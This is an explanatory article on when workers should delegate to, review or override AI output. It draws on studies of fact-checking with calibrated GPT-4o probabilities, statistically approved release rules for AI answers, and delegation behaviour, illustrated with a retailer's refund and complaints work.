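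Huang and colleagues chose these numbers to make the effects visible, not to estimate what happens in real workplaces. They also fitted the model to data on one clinician reading X-rays, as an illustration rather than a test. The clinician fully matched the experts' diagnoses in 17 of 38 cases when working alone and in 15 with the AI's predictions. The AI alone matched them in 14. The model implies that the clinician detects 9.3% of the AI's errors and should work without the AI. That detection rate depends on a difference of one case, 15 versus 14.

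The model also leaves out false alarms, in which a worker rejects correct work, and Huang and colleagues dropped the cases in which the clinician overruled a correct AI. At the retailer's refund gate, false alarms could make a review cost more than it saved. The model also omits anchoring, the influence of the AI's answer on a worker who redoes the task. It doesn't include learning or forgetting either, though an employee who delegates the complaints report for a year may lose the knowledge of customers' problems that she needs to check it.

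Behaviour in a real office is probably less abrupt. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises with the share of work delegated, workers near the threshold delegate only some of it. Varying the difficulty of the tasks also makes the boundaries less sharp. But the underlying conflict remains, and time pressure makes it worse. When time is tight, some workers who would have done the task by hand delegate it and don't check the result. A retailer could cause this by raising its daily quota because staff have an assistant.

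### Which cases need a person

The Monday report is a single piece of work, but the retailer can divide a queue of refund requests between software and employees. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested ways of dividing cases in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, made without internet access. The researchers had *calibrated* these probabilities, so that about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true.

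In July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They were right 73.5% of the time, and always following the AI would have made them right 73.3% of the time. Their accuracy depended heavily on how sure the AI was. When it gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, while following it would have been no better than tossing a coin. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed it.

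People spent less time on statements when the AI was confident, but their main problem was overconfidence in their own judgement. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true.

Agarwal and colleagues used these results to predict the accuracy of different arrangements.

| Who decides | What people see of the AI's probability | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The AI when it is confident, people otherwise | All of it | 75.1% |
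| The AI when it is confident, people otherwise | Nothing | 74.8% |
| The AI always | – | 73.3% |
| People always | All of it | 73.5% |
| People always | One of three levels | 73.2% |
| People always | Nothing | 67.3% |

That September, they tested new participants on all of these except full automation. Each result was within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction. Dividing the cases worked best, and showing people the AI's probability for the uncertain ones made no clear difference. Showing it mattered much more when people had to decide every case.

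The method requires measuring only how often people are right at each probability the AI might show them. It assumes that their accuracy depends only on that probability, not on the wording or on which cases the AI has already handled. Agarwal and colleagues found a few violations of this assumption, but the predictions were still largely accurate. An employer can therefore estimate the effect of a new AI model without repeating the experiment on people.

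When Agarwal and colleagues did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best arrangement gave people a much smaller but still substantial share of the statements. But it was negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

These comparisons ignore the cost of people's time. Participants took an average of 47 seconds per statement, which costs 39 cents at $30 an hour. On statements the AI put at 50%, a person was right 12 percentage points more often than the AI. Asking a person is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong answer costs more than about $3.25. As the AI becomes more certain, people's advantage shrinks, so a mistake has to cost more to justify asking them.

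The retailer shouldn't copy the 33% and 69% cut-offs. Its employees can look up orders and phone the courier, so they may have information the assistant lacks, which would justify giving them more cases. The experiment also treated both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but refusing an honest customer may cost the retailer more than paying a dishonest one.

### Earning the right to skip review

Agarwal and colleagues could calibrate the AI because they already knew which statements were true. A firm with a new assistant doesn't know which of the assistant's answers are correct until someone checks them. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) proposes a way to use a limited number of expert checks to decide which answers can go out unreviewed.

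In the systems they study, one AI writes an answer and another gives it a score between 0 and 1, with feedback. The first AI then revises its answer. A *release rule* sets a minimum score and a maximum number of rounds. The software releases the first answer that reaches the minimum score within that limit, and passes the task to a person if none does.

The firm first chooses an error tolerance, such as 5% of released answers, and a list of candidate rules. In a pilot, the software picks one of the rules' minimum scores at random for each task and works until an answer reaches it. An expert then judges that answer by the standards she applies to her own work. After the planned number of judgements, the firm tests each rule and approves it only if its errors were so few that the result would be unlikely at a true error rate of 5% or more. The firm then uses the approved rule that released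 the largest share of tasks. If no rule passes, people continue to do all the work.

The test is simplest with only one candidate rule. If 5% of released answers are wrong, the chance of seeing no errors in k answers is 0.95ᵏ. This falls below 10% at k = 45, so 45 answers without an error would be enough to approve the rule at 90% confidence. Testing many rules makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck, so each has to meet a stricter standard. Cho and Sun compared 30 rules in their case study, and the one that usually won would have needed about 88 answers without an error.

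At these settings, the method guarantees at least a 90% chance that the chosen rule keeps errors among released answers to 5% or less. This holds even if the AI's scores are a poor measure of quality, because approval depends on the experts' judgements. But the 5% limit applies to the average across all released answers, so one kind of question could have a much higher error rate. The guarantee also does not establish that any particular answer is correct.

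Cho and Sun tested the method on 8,495 questions about companies' financial reports. Ten rounds of revision raised the AI's accuracy from 54% to 89%, but the remaining 11% of wrong answers meant that releasing every answer would have exceeded the 5% limit. They also tried skipping expert checks and releasing answers that had received several high scores in a row. Depending on the score required, this either let through too many errors (5.7% to 8.2%) or released at most 1.3% of answers.

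With 1,000 expert judgements, the paper's own method released an average of 2.5% of answers, because 27 of 30 simulated pilots ended with no approved rule. With 5,000 judgements, it released 24% of answers, and 1.2% of those were wrong.

Making 5,000 judgements is a lot of checking to hand over a quarter of the work. If judging a pilot answer takes an expert as long as handling a live question, the firm recovers that time only after about 20,700 further questions. An insurer with thousands of similar queries a week might find this worthwhile. The retailer produces one complaints report a week, so even the simplest test, which requires 45 reports with no errors, would take most of a year.

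The closer a rule's error rate is to the limit, the more judgements the firm needs. Halving the gap between them roughly quadruples the number needed. In one of Cho and Sun's simulations, a gap of five percentage points required 600 judgements and a gap of one point required 16,300. They prove that no other method can avoid this growth, however it chooses which answers to check.

A rule that isn't approved is therefore not necessarily unsafe. On a set of harder questions, one rule had an error rate of 1.5% but was never approved under the 5% limit, even with 800 judgements.

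In their case study, Cho and Sun used the benchmark's answers, corrected with an AI tool and their own review, in place of live experts' judgements. Real experts miss errors, and the guarantee covers only the errors they notice. If an expert catches 70% of errors, a rule that is wrong 7.1% of the time will appear to be wrong 5% of the time. The doctors who checked AI drafts would have been unreliable judges for such a pilot.

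### When the work changes

The guarantee also holds only if live tasks come from the same mix as the pilot tasks and both AI models stay the same. Suppose the retailer approves a rule for customer replies. In the pilot, 90% of the released replies concern deliveries, with an error rate of 1%, and 10% concern warranties, with an error rate of 20%, so the overall rate is 2.9%. Then a faulty lamp goes on sale, and half of the released replies concern warranties. The overall rate rises to 10.5%, even though the error rate for each kind of reply is unchanged.

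A vendor's update to either model can also invalidate the pilot, even if it improves the answers on average, because the new scores may mean something different. A new refund policy can invalidate it too, since replies that were correct under the old policy may now promise customers too much. The pilot's results may also stop holding if customers learn which phrases get a quick refund.

A manager can undermine the guarantee by rerunning a failed pilot until one passes, even if the work hasn't changed. Each pilot has up to a 10% chance of approving a rule that breaks the limit, so five attempts could have up to a 41% chance of approving one.

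The retailer should therefore keep checking a random sample of released replies. In a sample of 50 a week, it would expect one or two errors before the faulty lamp and about five afterwards. It could also run separate pilots for deliveries and warranties, so that a change in the mix of the two does less damage, although each would need its own expert judgements. After a model update, it should go back to reviewing replies until a new pilot supports releasing them.

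### Helping employees choose what to delegate

In many workplaces, employees decide which cases to give to an AI. *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) examines what employees need to know to choose well. Its 240 participants predicted other people's incomes and could pass any case to an AI. Four groups received different information, which could include how incomes were distributed among people with a given characteristic, such as an occupation, and how accurate the AI was for those people.

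Facts about incomes led people to delegate less to the AI, and facts about the AI's accuracy led them to delegate more. The combined results of the person and the AI improved significantly only when people had both kinds of information.

This makes sense, because delegating well requires comparing the AI's performance with your own. Someone who learns that the AI is right 80% of the time for salespeople still doesn't know whether she would do better. Participants also delegated more of the cases they found difficult, which helps only if the AI is better at those cases. With an average of 60 people per group, the study could have missed a small benefit from one kind of information alone. Predicting a stranger's income also differs from handling a complaint, where the employee may have years of experience.

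Spitzer and colleagues gave people accuracy figures for different kinds of case, and the example of the complaints report shows why an overall figure isn't enough. At the firm's costs, a report is worth reviewing if the assistant's error rate is above about 7%, but above 25% the employee should write it herself.

Suppose the retailer splits the report into three, each taking as long as the original. The assistant gets 3% of the reports on late parcels wrong, 20% of those on breakages and 35% of those on warranty disputes. The employee should then send the late-parcel report unreviewed, review the breakage report and write the warranty report herself, which takes up 67 minutes of the firm's time in total. If she knows only that the assistant is wrong 19% of the time on average, she will review all three, which takes up 78 minutes.
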